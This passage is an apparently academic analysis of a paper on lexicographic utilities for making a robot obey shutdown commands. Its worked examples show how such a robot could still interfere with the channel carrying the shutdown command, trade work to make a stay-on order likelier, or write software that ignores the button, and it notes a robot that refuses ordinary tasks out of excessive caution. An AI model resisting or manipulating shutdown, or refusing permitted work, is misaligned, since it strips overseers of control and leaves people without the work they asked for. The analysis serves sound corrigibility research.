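They admit this may look obvious, but it matters for training. If the training data omit the command, the robot will learn whichever preference is more common in the data and try to prevent or cause shutdown in general. They suggest building the bonus into the robot and having it learn only the value of tasks.

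### When no finite bonus is enough

A bonus of 11 fails once the robot has two tasks, because blocking shutdown could then gain it 20. Designers can raise the bonus, but a long enough list of tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so a robot that had obeyed its command would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

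The difficulty arises because ordinary numbers are Archimedean, which means that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any other amount. With a non-Archimedean utility, some things outrank any quantity of others. Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic utility, in which the robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown command, and compares the value of the tasks only to break ties. This ranks options as a large enough bonus would, and it keeps working however many tasks there are.

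The paper's title claims that safety *requires* such utilities, but the proofs support a weaker conclusion. If the robot will never have more than 1,000 tasks, each worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 10,001 is enough. An infinite gap is necessary only if the total value at stake has no limit.

### Before the command arrives

BLOCK overrides a command the human has already given, but much of the shutdown problem concerns what an agent does while it can still affect the command. Benavoli and colleagues say they do not model time, and they acknowledge Thornley's point that an agent may accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

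Suppose we extend their design by having the robot compare expected values, first for obedience and then for tasks. If it is sure that it could obey either command, obedience doesn't affect its choice. Suppose it expects to do work worth 40 if it stays on and 0 if it shuts down, and there is a 0.5 chance that the human will tell it to shut down. It can reduce that chance to 0.1 by interfering with the channel that carries the command, but this loses 1 unit of task value whether or not it is shut down. Leaving the channel alone is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20, and interfering is worth (0.9 × 40) − 1 = 35, so the robot interferes.

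Ranking obedience above work can make matters worse. If the robot is 99.9 per cent sure it could obey a command to stay on, but only 99 per cent sure it could obey one to shut down, it scores higher on obedience when the human tells it to stay on. It would therefore sacrifice any amount of work to make that command more likely.

The assistance game provides some protection, because a robot that is unsure of the human's preferences has a reason to hear a shutdown order she would give if its work were harming her. A robot that is confident in a wrong estimate of her preferences has no such reason, and that is when people most need the button. This extended robot would not manage the news, however, because it uses the real chance of each command and receives no compensation for shutting down. In the coin example, an arm that shuts it down after tails therefore leaves its expected utility at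 5.

Benavoli and colleagues don't discuss successors, and their shutdown variable covers only the robot itself. In the heavy machinery example, software that obeys the button was worth 100 and software that ignores it 101. The robot can follow its own shutdown command with either, so it chooses between them by how much each is worth. Unlike the U-agent, it isn't compensated for harm after a shutdown, so it counts that harm. If there is a 0.1 chance of a shutdown, and the human would then lose 20 because the machines kept running, the disobedient software is worth only 101 − 2 = 99. The robot then writes the obedient software, provided it has learned that she minds. If her recorded choices never involved such machines, it may not know that she does, unless it is uncertain enough to ask.

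Designers could instead count a shutdown as complete only when all the robot's machines had stopped, but the robot could never be completely certain that it had found and stopped every one. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar problem with a strict rule against killing. A robot might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid this problem, which is reasonable for a robot switching itself off. But a robot responsible for many machines would always choose to check again before doing its work.
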